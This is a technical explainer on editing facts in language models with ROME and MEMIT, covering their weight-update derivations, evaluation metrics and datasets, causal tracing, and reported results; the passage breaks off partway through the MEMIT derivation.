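# Editing one fact or many in a language model: accuracy, generalisation and side effects of rank-one and batch methods

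## What an edit changes and how its success is measured

Model editing changes one or many facts in a large language model without retraining it. In the most studied approach, locate-then-edit, researchers pick the layers they think hold a fact and compute a change to the weights there, which are the numbers set during training. ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), released in 2022, writes one fact per update. MEMIT, released the same year, writes thousands at once, as do two later methods, PMET and EMMET. Until 2025, most experiments used Llama-2 or two models that are now several generations old, GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion weights) and GPT-J (6 billion). Newer work uses Llama-3 and Qwen.

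A typical request is to make a language model complete "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "baseball" instead of "basketball". *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022), which introduced MEMIT, represents such a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, here (Michael Jordan, plays sport, basketball). The edit keeps the subject and relation and replaces the object. Requests are directional, so "Tim Cook is CEO of Apple" and "The CEO of Apple is Tim Cook" count as two facts, and changing both takes two edits.

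Language models go out of date, and some facts never made it into them. The MEMIT project page (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, *Mass Editing Memory in a Transformer*) shows GPT-3 placing the star Arneb in Aquila, when it belongs to Lepus, and naming Mike Pence as the current vice president. Retraining could fix both errors, but *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) still describes it as expensive and often impractical for a model of modern size. A cheaper option is to leave the weights alone and put the new fact in the prompt, as one editor tested in *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors* (Pohl, Ploner and Akbik, 2025) does. But a prompt can hold only so many facts, and past that limit the user needs a search system to fetch the right ones for each question. A weight edit takes up no space in the prompt and needs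 no search system.

### The part of the network that changes

A transformer, the kind of network behind these models, reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it keeps a running list of numbers, the hidden state, and passes it up through a stack of layers. Each layer adds two things to the state:

$$h^{l} = h^{l-1} + a^{l} + m^{l}$$

Here $h^{l}$ is the token's state after layer $l$. Attention produces $a^{l}$, bringing in information from earlier tokens. The feed-forward block, which many papers call the MLP, produces $m^{l}$ and works on one token at a time. After the last layer, the model turns the final token's state into a probability for every possible next token.

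Locate-then-edit methods mostly change the feed-forward block, which has two matrices:

$$m^{l} = W_{out}\,\sigma\big(W_{in}\,\gamma(h^{l-1})\big)$$

$W_{in}$ maps the state to a longer vector, $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function, $\gamma$ rescales the input, and $W_{out}$ maps the result back to the original length. In GPT-2 XL, the state has 1,600 numbers and the longer vector has 6,400. The edit changes only $W_{out}$, in one layer or a few. Each $W_{out}$ holds about 10 million of the model's 1.5 billion weights.

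The idea that this block works as a memory goes back to Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*. They treat each of the thousands of units in the stretched vector as a small memory cell. Its key is a pattern in the input that switches the unit on, and its value is a vector that pushes the output towards certain next words. They sampled 160 keys from a 16-layer model and had graduate students read the 25 text fragments that activated each key most strongly. The students found at least one recognisable pattern for every key. One key, for example, responded to text ending in a time range, such as opening hours. The evidence about values was weaker. In the upper layers, the word a value favoured most matched the next word of the fragment that most activated its key in at most about 3.5% of cells. That is far above chance, but in the lower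 layers the rate was close to zero. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses the same equation and presents the memory reading as one interpretation of it.

ROME, the method in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022), treats the whole matrix $W_{out}$ as a single memory rather than working unit by unit. This follows work on associative memories from 1972. Any matrix can store pairs of vectors, so that multiplying it by a key $k$ gives approximately the matching value $v$. For the Jordan edit, the key is the vector that enters $W_{out}$ at the last token of "Michael Jordan", and it represents the subject. The value is the vector that $W_{out}$ should return for that key so that the model outputs "baseball". The difference between this value and what the current matrix returns, $v - W_{out}k$,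 is called the residual. The edit replaces $W_{out}$ with a matrix that returns $v$ for $k$ and changes the output for other keys as little as possible.

These models process text from left to right, so nothing after the name can affect the key. "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" and "Michael Jordan was born in" therefore produce the same key, and the edited matrix returns the new value for both.

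### Four tests for one edit

An edit can fail in several ways, so researchers test it with several prompts. For the Jordan request they could look like this:

| Measure | Test prompt | What counts as a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" | baseball |
| Generalisation | "What sport does Michael Jordan play professionally?" | baseball |
| Specificity | "What sport does Kobe Bryant play?" | basketball, as before |
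| Fluency | "Michael Jordan is", then free text | normal prose, not "baseball baseball baseball" |

Efficacy is the share of edits that succeed on the prompt used to make them. Generalisation is the share that also succeed on paraphrases of that prompt. Specificity, which some papers call locality, is the share of tested facts outside the edit that stay unchanged.

Researchers measure fluency by letting the edited model write freely and computing the entropy of its two-word and three-word sequences, which shows how varied they are. If the model repeats itself, a few sequences make up most of the text and the entropy drops. Unedited GPT-J scores about 622 on the scale that the ROME and MEMIT papers use.

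The combined score is the harmonic mean of efficacy, generalisation and specificity, and excludes fluency. In Meng and colleagues' ROME experiments, for example, GPT-J scored 100 for efficacy, 96.6 for generalisation and 10.3 for specificity after ordinary fine-tuning, which here means continuing to train one layer on the new fact.

$$\frac{3}{\frac{1}{100}+\frac{1}{96.6}+\frac{1}{10.3}} = \frac{3}{0.0100+0.0104+0.0971} \approx 25.5$$

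The ordinary average of the fine-tuned model's three scores would be 69, which is high for a model that now gets nearly nine in ten neighbouring facts wrong. The harmonic mean stays closer to the lowest score. Unedited GPT-J has a harmonic mean of 23.6, because its specificity is high but its efficacy is low, so fine-tuning achieved almost nothing by this measure. ROME scored 91.5. The fine-tuned model's fluency also fell to 388. The combined score leaves fluency out, so fluency is worth reading separately.

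### CounterFact and zsRE

Most test prompts come from two datasets. zsRE (zero-shot relation extraction) is a question-answering set that predates model editing, and the target answers in its edits are true. In the version the ROME paper used, each of 10,000 records has a fact to write, a paraphrase, and one unrelated fact for the specificity test.

Meng and colleagues built CounterFact for the ROME paper because they found zsRE too easy a test. Each of its 21,919 records specifies a false statement to write into the model. One record changes the American football player Percy Snow's position from linebacker to goaltender. It includes two paraphrases of the original prompt, which can be deliberately awkward. One puts an unrelated sentence about a Mexican writer before the question of which position Snow plays. Ten neighbourhood prompts are about other people who really are linebackers, such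 as Clay Matthews Jr. Further prompts have the model generate free text about Snow.

One reason CounterFact is harder than zsRE is that its target answers are false. A true answer may already be fairly likely before the edit, so a small change is enough, but a false answer usually starts out much less likely than the true one. Pohl and colleagues measured how often the target tokens were already unedited GPT-J's top choice, and found a rate of 0.278 on zsRE and 0.095 on CounterFact.

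Measured side effects also depend on which unrelated facts are tested. zsRE draws its unrelated fact at random, so it is unlikely to be close to the edit. CounterFact picks subjects that share the edited fact's old answer. These tend to have internal representations close to the edited subject's, where damage from an edit should appear first. The ROME paper's results for fine-tuned GPT-2 XL show how much damage a random choice can hide. Specificity fell only from 24.2 to 23.2 on zsRE, but from 78.1 to 40.4 on CounterFact.

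Neither specificity test covers other facts about the edited subject. After an edit to Michael Jordan's sport, for example, they check Kobe Bryant's sport but not Jordan's birthplace, even though the birthplace is the one that shares a key with the edit.

zsRE also scores specificity against reference answers that the model may not have given even before the edit. Liu and colleagues asked an unedited Llama-3-8B-Instruct 2,000 of the specificity questions, and another model judged that only about 33% of the replies agreed with the dataset. For the other two thirds, a "wrong" answer after an edit is no evidence that the edit changed anything. Instead of using the reference answers, they measure how much the model's output probabilities change after an edit, which seems closer to what specificity is supposed to mean.

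### What counts as a success

All of these percentages depend on how a single test is judged, and two rules are most common. Probability comparison counts an edit as a success if the model gives the new answer a higher probability than the old one, while greedy-output match requires the model's top-ranked tokens to match the new answer. CounterFact results normally use probability comparison. zsRE results use greedy-output match because, as *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) points out, zsRE has no old answer to compare with.

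Suppose an edited model gives these (invented) probabilities for the next word:

| Prompt | golf | baseball | basketball | all other words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" | 0.34 | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.29 |
| "Kobe Bryant plays the sport of" | 0.45 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.35 |

On the Jordan prompt, the edit passes the probability comparison because baseball has a higher probability than basketball (0.22 against 0.15). It fails the greedy match because the model's most probable answer is "golf". The Bryant prompt also passes the probability comparison, since basketball is still more probable than baseball, so the edit gets a full specificity score even though the model's top answer for Bryant is also "golf". For a one-word answer, the greedy match is always at least as strict as the probability comparison, because the top-ranked word must be more probable than every other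 word, including the old answer.

Teacher forcing also complicates the scoring of longer answers. One edit in Liu and colleagues' paper moves the computer scientist Watts Humphrey from the Illinois Institute of Technology to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. If the edit fails completely, the model's first word is still "Illinois". Under teacher forcing, the evaluator marks that word wrong, then feeds in the correct word, "Massachusetts", and asks for the next one. The model easily predicts "Institute", "of" and "Technology", so if each word is one token, the failed edit scores three out of four, or 0.75. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) instead treats free-running output as a core measure, in which the model continues from its own words, so an early mistake affects the rest of the answer.

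Liu and colleagues measured the teacher-forced token accuracy of unedited Llama-3-8B-Instruct on zsRE questions. It was 40.6% on questions where the model agreed with the dataset and 37.6% where it disagreed. Because this score barely separates right answers from wrong ones, it is a poor measure of the damage an edit causes.

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, measured how much such shortcuts inflate the methods' scores. They built QAEdit, a set of ordinary quiz-style questions, and scored the same edits twice, once with the usual shortcuts and once with task instructions in the prompt, free-running output, and another language model as judge. On Llama-3-8b, ROME's efficacy fell from 0.987 to 0.691 and MEMIT's from 0.967 to 0.649. Part of the gap arises because the usual scoring cuts the output off at the length of the correct answer, which hides whatever the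 model would have written next. Asked when April Fools' Day ends at noon, one edited model gave the target answer, "April 1st", but then added that April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd.

The alternatives also have flaws. *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (2026) notes that exact matching on free-running text penalises synonyms and differences in formatting. Searching a longer output for the target string can be too lenient. Pohl and colleagues show a model completing "Alcide De Gasperi worked in" with a paragraph about the Italian parliament, which counts as correct because a later sentence mentions that he was born in Rome. They also found that the choice of rule can change which method scores best, so an efficacy of 99% is hard to interpret without knowing which rule was used.

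### One edit, a batch, or a series

The other thing to know about any result is how the edits went in. *Model Editing Harms General Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) separates two questions that are easy to run together: how many facts go into each update, and how many updates the same model receives. Crossing them gives four situations. With 1,000 facts to test, they are:

- **One edit to a fresh model.** The researcher writes one fact, tests it, restores the original weights and moves on to the next. No model ever holds more than one edit.
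- **A batch edit.** One jointly computed update writes all 1,000 facts.
- **Sequential edits.** The researcher makes 1,000 updates of one fact each, every one into the model that the last one left behind.
- **Sequential-batch edits.** Ten updates of 100 facts each go into the same model, one after another.

*Is Bigger Edit Batch Size Always Better?* (2024) treats sequential editing as sequential-batch editing with a batch size of one. Under the definition in *Rethinking Residual Distribution in Locate-then-Edit Model Editing* (2025), the model must still give the right answers for every earlier batch after the last one has been applied, so testing each batch only when it is applied is not enough.

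*A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (Gupta, Sajnani and Anumanchipalli, 2024), which introduced EMMET, tested a batch size of 1,024 on three separate batches and averaged the results over all 3,072 facts. The average therefore describes models holding 1,024 edits each, not one model holding 3,072.

Yang and colleagues tested the same editors on separate edits and on sequential ones, and the results differed greatly. With a fresh copy of Llama-3-8b for every QAEdit question, a corrected version of ROME reached the efficacy of 0.691 given above, under the stricter scoring. After 1,000 sequential edits to a single copy, its efficacy was 0.001. But sequential edits can do as well as a batch. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) derives a sequential version of MEMIT whose result is mathematically the same as that of one batch edit, and on Qwen3-8B one implementation of it had the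 same reported scores as the batch editor after 10,000 edits.

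## Writing one fact: the rank-one update

ROME makes every edit in the same layer, which its designers chose with an experiment called causal tracing. For each new fact, it computes a key for the subject and a value for the new answer, then solves an equation for the change to $W_{out}$ that links the key to the value. Meng and colleagues built ROME mainly to test their account of where GPT models store facts, not as a practical tool for large-scale work.

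### Tracing a fact to a layer

Causal tracing compares three runs of a model on one prompt, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which should continue with "Seattle". In the first run, the model processes the prompt normally and the researchers save every hidden state. In the second, they add random noise to the vectors for the subject's tokens before the first layer, which makes "Seattle" much less likely. In the third, they keep the noise but restore one saved state, at one token and one layer, and run the rest of the computation. If "Seattle" becomes likely again, that state carried information about the answer.

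Meng and colleagues ran this on 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL knew. The right answer had an average probability of 27.0% in the normal run and 8.5% with the noise. Restoring a single state at the last token of the subject, in layer 15, recovered 8.7 percentage points on average. To find out which part of the layer was responsible, they restored only the feed-forward output or only the attention output. Restoring one layer's output had almost no effect, so they restored about ten neighbouring layers at a time. At the last subject token, this recovered up to 6.6 points for the feed-forward blocks and 1.6 for attention.

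They concluded that feed-forward blocks in the middle layers recall facts about a subject as the model processes the last token of the subject's name. They also conjectured that any one of those layers could hold a given fact. If so, the exact choice of layer should matter little. For GPT-2 XL they chose layer 18 of 48, near the centre of the feed-forward effect.

These are averages, and some names differ. The decisive token was "Windows" in "Windows Media Player" and "Mitsubishi" in "Mitsubishi Electric", but ROME always uses the last token.

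### Finding the key and the value

The key can change with the words before the subject's name but not with those after it, so ROME puts short random texts before the name and averages the resulting vectors. The paper's main text reports 50 prefixes, but its appendix reports 20. Removing the prefixes lowered the combined score on CounterFact from 89.2 to 86.1. Using longer prefixes or more of them made almost no difference.

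Finding the value takes gradient descent, the same step-by-step procedure that trains a network, but here it adjusts one vector and leaves all the weights alone. ROME replaces the feed-forward output at the last subject token with an adjustable vector $z$ and looks for the $z$ that minimises

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} -\log P_z\big[\text{baseball} \mid x_j + p\big] \;+\; D_{KL}\big(P_z[\,\cdot \mid p'\,]\;\|\;P[\,\cdot \mid p'\,]\big)$$

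Here $p$ is the prompt "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the $x_j$ are the random prefixes, and $p'$ is "Michael Jordan is a". The first term gets smaller as "baseball" gets more likely. The second, weighted by a constant, measures how far the model's predictions after $p'$ have moved from the original ones. The search takes at most 20 steps, and the whole edit takes about two seconds for GPT-2 XL on one A6000 graphics card.

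The second term is meant to prevent what Meng and colleagues call essence drift, where an edit to one property changes what kind of thing the subject is. It doesn't always work. After an edit that made Microsoft the developer of the video game *Sonic Drift 2*, GPT-2 XL wrote that Microsoft had used the game for years as "a standard for Microsoft Office".

### Solving for the smallest disturbance

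ROME then replaces $W_{out}$ with a new matrix $\hat{W}$ that satisfies $\hat{W}k = v$. Many matrices do, because $W_{out}$ has far more weights than this condition has equations. ROME chooses the one that least changes the outputs for keys the model already uses. To sample those keys, Meng and colleagues ran the model on Wikipedia text and collected 100,000 vectors entering $W_{out}$, at all kinds of tokens and not only names.

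Gupta and colleagues write the problem as follows, with the sampled keys as the columns of $K_0$ and the original matrix as $W_0$:

$$\min_{\hat{W}} \;\|\hat{W}K_0 - W_0K_0\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat{W}k = v$$

Let $\Delta = \hat{W} - W_0$ be the change and $r = v - W_0k$ the residual. The quantity to minimise, the preservation cost, becomes

$$\|\Delta K_0\|^2 = \mathrm{tr}(\Delta\, C_0\, \Delta^T), \qquad C_0 = K_0K_0^T$$

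and the condition becomes $\Delta k = r$. $C_0$ is the sum of each sampled key's outer product with itself, which is the table of all products of its entries. It makes a change expensive in directions that many existing keys share, and cheap in directions the model rarely uses.

The standard tool for a minimum under a condition is a Lagrange multiplier. With one multiplier for each output number, collected in a vector $\mu$, the function to differentiate is

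$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{tr}(\Delta C_0 \Delta^T) - \mu^T(\Delta k - r)$$

Setting its derivative with respect to $\Delta$ to zero gives $\Delta C_0 = \mu k^T$, so $\Delta = \mu k^T C_0^{-1}$. Putting this into $\Delta k = r$ gives $\mu\,(k^T C_0^{-1} k) = r$. The expression in brackets is a single number, so dividing by it gives $\mu$ and with it the update:

$$\Delta = (v - W_0k)\,\frac{k^T C_0^{-1}}{k^T C_0^{-1} k}$$

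To check, multiply $\Delta$ by $k$. The fraction becomes 1 and leaves exactly the residual.

Meng and colleagues derive the same formula from a stronger assumption. They assume that $W_0$ is already the best possible fit to all the key–value pairs it stores, whereas Gupta and colleagues only require its outputs to stay as close as possible to what they were. The formula requires $C_0$ to have an inverse. In GPT-2 XL this takes at least 6,400 linearly independent keys, so a sample of 100,000 is normally plenty, and the same $C_0$ can be reused for every edit. The scale of $C_0$ doesn't matter, because multiplying it by a constant changes the numerator and denominator of the fraction by the same factor.

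The update $\Delta$ is a column of numbers (the residual) times a row of numbers (the fraction), so it has rank one, meaning that every row of $\Delta$ is a multiple of the same row. In GPT-2 XL, the column has 1,600 numbers and the row has 6,400, and together they determine the change to all 10 million weights in the matrix. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) uses this regularity to identify which layer of a model someone has edited.

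The rank also limits what the edit can do to other inputs. For any other key $x$, the output changes by

$$\Delta x = (v - W_0k)\,\frac{k^T C_0^{-1} x}{k^T C_0^{-1} k}$$

The fraction is a single number, so the edit moves every output along the same line and only the amount differs. The output for a key that has little in common with Michael Jordan's barely moves. If Kobe Bryant's key is similar to Jordan's, his output gets part of the change meant to produce "baseball".

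Dividing by $k^T C_0^{-1} k$ caused problems in the original implementation. Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026) show in *KnowledgeDebugger*, a tool for inspecting edits, a single edit severely damaging GPT-2 XL. The edit changed China's location to Antarctica, using a prompt that began with "China". The model's perplexity, which measures how badly it predicts ordinary text, rose 50-fold, and both the denominator and the size of the weight change were about a thousand times outside their usual range. Edits to "Sri Lanka", which also began its prompt but is longer than one token, and to "Germany" in mid-sentence did no such damage. The problem arises when the subject is a single token at the very beginning of the prompt. A corrected version, R-ROME, avoids it. R-ROME uses the averaged key consistently throughout the formula, as Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026) explain in *Golden Layers and Where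 to Find Them*.

### A worked example with two weights

Suppose $W_{out}$ has two inputs and one output, so it consists of two weights, and both start at zero: $W_0 = (0, 0)$. The sampled keys are $(2, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$. Their outer products add up to

$$C_0 = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The new fact has the key $k = (1, 1)$ and the target value 1. The matrix currently returns 0 for this key, so the residual is 1. Then $k^T C_0^{-1} = (0.25, 1)$ and $k^T C_0^{-1} k = 1.25$, and the update is

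$$\Delta = 1 \times \frac{(0.25,\; 1)}{1.25} = (0.2,\; 0.8)$$

Other updates also reach the target, but they change the outputs for the two existing keys more. Both outputs were 0 before the edit, so the preservation error is the sum of their squared new values.

| Change to the weights | Output for $(1,1)$ | Output for $(2,0)$ | Output for $(0,1)$ | Preservation cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even: (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.25 |
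| Second weight only: (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| ROME: (0.2, 0.8) | 1 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.80 |

ROME puts most of the change on the second weight because the existing keys use it less. The resulting disturbance is 0.8, the smallest possible for any change that reaches the target. Even so, the effect on a single key can be large. The key $(0, 1)$ now returns 0.8 instead of 0, which is most of the way to the new fact's value. This happens because ROME requires the output for $k$ to equal the target exactly, whatever the effect on other keys. A real model has thousands of input directions instead of two, so there is usually more room to avoid existing keys.

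### How well single edits work

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on GPT-2 XL using 7,500 CounterFact records, writing one fact at a time. They compared it with ordinary fine-tuning of one layer, a constrained version that limits how much each weight can change, and MEND, which trains a second network to predict the weight changes. They scored the edits by comparing probabilities.

| GPT-2 XL | Efficacy | Generalisation | Specificity | Combined score |
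|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 | 30.5 |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 | 65.1 |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 | 66.9 |
| MEND | 99.1 | 65.4 | 37.9 | 57.9 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 | 89.2 |

All four editors could make the model state the new fact on the original prompt, but only ROME also did so on paraphrases without disturbing many neighbouring facts. On 2,000 records with GPT-J, ROME scored 99.9 for efficacy, 99.1 for generalisation and 78.9 for specificity, down from 83.0 before editing. Its edits were strongest on the original prompt. In GPT-2 XL, the new answer's probability exceeded the old one's by 97.9 percentage points on that prompt and by 62.7 points on paraphrases.

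The methods' scores differed less on the easier zsRE questions. ROME had an efficacy of 99.8%, but two editors trained on zsRE data did better on paraphrases.

Free text from the edited model illustrates these scores. After an edit that changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, GPT-2 XL described him working with "a fellow physician", Joseph Lister, and credited him with the first vaccine. It still described the physicist Robert Millikan as an astronomer, a mistake it had also made before the edit. Fifteen volunteers compared text from ROME and constrained fine-tuning across 50 edits. They were 1.8 times as likely to choose ROME's text as the more consistent with the new fact, but they found it somewhat less fluent, a difference that the automatic fluency score did not show.

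Single edits work about as well on newer models. *Is Bigger Edit Batch Size Always Better?* reports that ROME scored 100 for efficacy, 98.1 for generalisation and 85.7 for specificity on Llama-3-8B, and that MEMIT did equally well when writing one fact at a time. Those tests again compared probabilities, whereas Xu, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Reversal Curse in Model Editing*, required the model's top answer to be the right one. In a later version of their paper, which adds Llama-3-8B and Qwen-3-8B, ROME's efficacy was still above 98% and its generalisation above 91% on both models, but its specificity was only 53.6% on Llama-3 and 55.5% on Qwen-3. The scoring rule may not account for the whole difference, because they also used their own dataset.

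### Edits tied to the subject's name

$W_{out}$ outputs the new value only when its input is close to the stored key. "Michael Jordan" produces that key, but a description such as "the most famous player in Chicago Bulls history" ends in different tokens and may produce a quite different one, in which case the model gives its original answer.

Datta and colleagues tested R-ROME on questions that go beyond paraphrasing the edited fact. In one dataset, WikiCounterfact, these questions use another name for the subject, require a further reasoning step, or ask about something that follows logically from the edit. With the best layer chosen separately for each set of prompts, accuracy on these questions was 30% for GPT-2 XL, 62% for Llama-2-7B and 67% for Gemma-3-12B, compared with 94% to 99% on the original prompts. The newer models did clearly better on these questions, but the scores average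 all three kinds, so they don't show how much of the remaining gap comes from using another name for the subject.

Jordan's birthplace and date of birth share the edited key, so the edit can change them too. The search for $v$ keeps the model's predictions steady only after "Michael Jordan is a".

### Edits that work in one direction

Suppose an edit makes a model say that Paris is the capital of England. A person who believed this would also say that the capital of England is Paris. Xu and colleagues tested whether edited models do the same, again making one edit at a time and keeping only cases where the unedited model gave the original answer to the reverse question. In Llama-3-8B, ROME succeeded on 98.7% of the edit prompts but on 0.24% of the reverse questions. In Qwen-3-8B, the figures were 98.1% and 0.26%.

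This is expected, because the question "What is the capital of England?" doesn't contain the word "Paris", so the key for Paris never enters the edited matrix. When the question named both places, as in "Whether the capital of England is Paris?", it contained the word that can trigger the edit, but the edited Llama-3 still gave the new answer only 35% of the time. Putting the new fact and worked examples in the prompt, without changing the weights, raised the score on the open reverse questions to 52%.

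Whether an edit carries over to the reverse of a fact also depends on how the model learned its facts. *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing* (2025) trained models from scratch on synthetic networks of related facts. Some of them learned to represent relations in a form that works in both directions, and in those models an edit to one fact carried over to its reverse. Changing weights therefore does not always produce a one-way edit.

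Masked diffusion language models read in both directions and fill in blanks anywhere in a text, instead of always predicting the next word. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) notes that even in these models, an update fitted to one key can have no effect on the reverse question. The paper's remedy is to build keys from both sides of the statement. With ROME, the equivalent is a second edit with England as the subject.

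### Does tracing find the best layer?

Meng and colleagues checked their choice of layer by running ROME at different layers and token positions in GPT-2 XL. Edits worked best at the last token of the subject and in the middle layers, and generalisation peaked at layer 18. On average, these results agreed with the tracing.

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) found that edits to an individual fact did not work better where the tracing effect for that fact was stronger. They took 652 facts that GPT-J knew and edited each of them at nine layers. At layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to only 94.8%.

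High success rates can't be the main reason tracing added so little. Average edit success was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every layer except the last, which left little variation for even a good predictor to explain. But when Hase and colleagues repeated the analysis on paraphrases, where the layer explained only 27.9% of the variation, tracing still added just 2.4 percentage points.

Their own explanation is that an edit can work in a layer other than the one that stores the fact. Each layer adds to the hidden state, so a strong enough change in one layer can override what the others contribute. This fits an example from Benz and colleagues. In unedited GPT-2 XL, the first sign of South Africa as Elon Musk's birthplace appeared among the top ten candidate words at layer 39. After a ROME edit at layer 17 that changed the birthplace to Germany, "Germany" was already the top candidate at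 layer 24, so the edit had changed the model's process as well as its answer. Benz and colleagues also found that rewording a prompt can move the traced location. Tracing three sentences about the Eiffel Tower being in Paris gave layers 12, 16 and 20.

Tracing is still useful. Hase and colleagues credit it with pointing to the last subject token, where ROME does work better than at other tokens. In some other kinds of model, it has also been a better guide to which layers to edit. In *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026), layers with stronger tracing effects gave better edits. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.98 between tracing and editing success across the layers of one model, LLaDA, but only 0.33 for another, Dream. Edits to Dream kept working well beyond the layers that tracing picked out.

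The more direct approach is to edit at each layer and compare the results. *Is Bigger Edit Batch Size Always Better?* did this for Llama-3-8B, making 1,000 separate edits at each layer. Layer 1, the second of 32 (counting from 0), was best. It was also best for Llama-2-7B, although earlier work had recommended layer 5. Neither layer is close to the middle of the network, where tracing had placed the facts in GPT-2 XL.

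Such a search doesn't have to cover every fact. Datta and colleagues tried every layer on about a tenth of each dataset and used the best one for the rest. For GPT-2 XL on zsRE, the layer that did best on about 100 facts reached 99.6% on the remaining 1,000, compared with 99.9% for the best layer in hindsight. They also propose a faster method that needs no trial edits. For each layer, it compares the weight changes that would most affect the old answer with those that would most affect the new one, then picks the layer where both are large and closely aligned. This took between a thirtieth and a sixtieth of the time of a full search, while tracing was sometimes no faster than a full search. With ROME, R-ROME and EMMET on GPT-2 XL, the layers it chose did better than those chosen by tracing in nearly every comparison, though the overall score rose by only about 2% on average. Layers chosen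 by tracing did better than random ones.

The best layer also depends on what the user wants from the edit. On CounterFact with Gemma-3-12B, R-ROME generalised best to paraphrases at layer 40 and did the least damage to neighbouring facts at layer 0. Its overall score was highest at layer 11.

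## Writing many facts in one update

ROME's formula takes one key and one value, so writing a second fact means running it again on the edited matrix. In the toy example, ROME set the two weights to (0.2, 0.8), which return the target 1 for the key (1, 1). Suppose a second fact has the key (1, 0) and the same target. The edited matrix returns 0.2 for this key, so ROME adds 0.8 to the first weight, giving (1, 0.8). This corrects the second fact but raises the output for the first from 1 to 1.8. The weights (1, 0) would have returned 1 for both facts and disturbed the existing keys less.

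Finding such weights requires a formula that handles all the keys at once. MEMIT and EMMET each have one, and they differ mainly in how strictly the new facts must match their targets.

### Fitting old and new facts together

Let the columns of $K$ be the keys of the new facts, the columns of $V$ their values, and $R = V - W_0K$ their residuals. As they did for ROME, Meng and colleagues assume that training has left $W_0$ as the best least-squares fit to the pairs it already stores, with keys $K_0$ and values $V_0$. Setting the derivative of the squared error $\|WK_0 - V_0\|^2$ to zero gives what textbooks call the normal equation:

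$$W_0K_0K_0^T = V_0K_0^T$$

MEMIT looks for a new matrix $\hat{W} = W_0 + \Delta$ that fits the old and new pairs together, so it minimises

$$\|\hat{W}K_0 - V_0\|^2 + \|\hat{W}K - V\|^2$$

The normal equation for this larger problem is

$$(W_0 + \Delta)(K_0K_0^T + KK^T) = V_0K_0^T + VK^T$$

Subtracting the first equation from the second removes $V_0$. This matters in practice, because a trained model doesn't come with a list of the values it stores. With $C_0 = K_0K_0^T$, what remains is

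$$\Delta\,(C_0 + KK^T) = (V - W_0K)K^T = RK^T$$

and therefore

$$\Delta = RK^T(C_0 + KK^T)^{-1}$$

MEMIT minimises the total squared error across new and old keys, allowing some error on both, whereas ROME must match its target exactly. For 1,000 facts, MEMIT's update has a rank of at most 1,000, compared with one for ROME's.

### What lambda trades

The keys stored in training are unknown, like the values, so MEMIT estimates $C_0$ from a sample. It averages the outer product of each sampled key with itself and multiplies the result by a factor, $\lambda$. Meng and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 15,000 for GPT-J and 20,000 for GPT-NeoX, a model with 20 billion weights. Setting $\lambda$ to 15,000 amounts to assuming that the matrix holds 15,000 old keys, each counting as much as one new fact. The scale of $C_0$ determines how close MEMIT's update gets to the target, whereas it cancels out in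 ROME's formula.

The first toy fact has $k = (1, 1)$ and a residual of 1, so

$$C_0 + kk^T = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Delta = \left(\tfrac{1}{9},\; \tfrac{4}{9}\right)$$

The edited matrix now returns 5/9, or 0.556, instead of 1. Dividing $C_0$ by 100, which is the same as dividing $\lambda$ by 100, raises the output to 0.992. The last column of the table measures the preservation cost with the original $C_0$ in every row.

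| Update | Output for (1,1) | Output for (2,0) | Output for (0,1) | Preservation cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 1 | 0.400 | 0.800 | 0.800 |
| MEMIT | 0.556 | 0.222 | 0.444 | 0.247 |
| MEMIT, $C_0$ divided by 100 | 0.992 | 0.397 | 0.794 | 0.787 |

In all three rows the second weight changes four times as much as the first. For a single fact in a single layer, MEMIT's update is ROME's update made smaller. A standard identity for inverses gives

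$$k^T(C_0 + kk^T)^{-1} = \frac{k^TC_0^{-1}}{1 + \rho}, \qquad \rho = k^TC_0^{-1}k$$

ROME divides the same row by $\rho$ instead of $1 + \rho$, so MEMIT delivers the fraction $\rho/(1+\rho)$ of the residual. In the example, $\rho$ is 1.25 and the fraction is 1.25/2.25, or about 0.556. With the smaller $C_0$, $\rho$ is 125 and the fraction is 125/126, or about 0.992.

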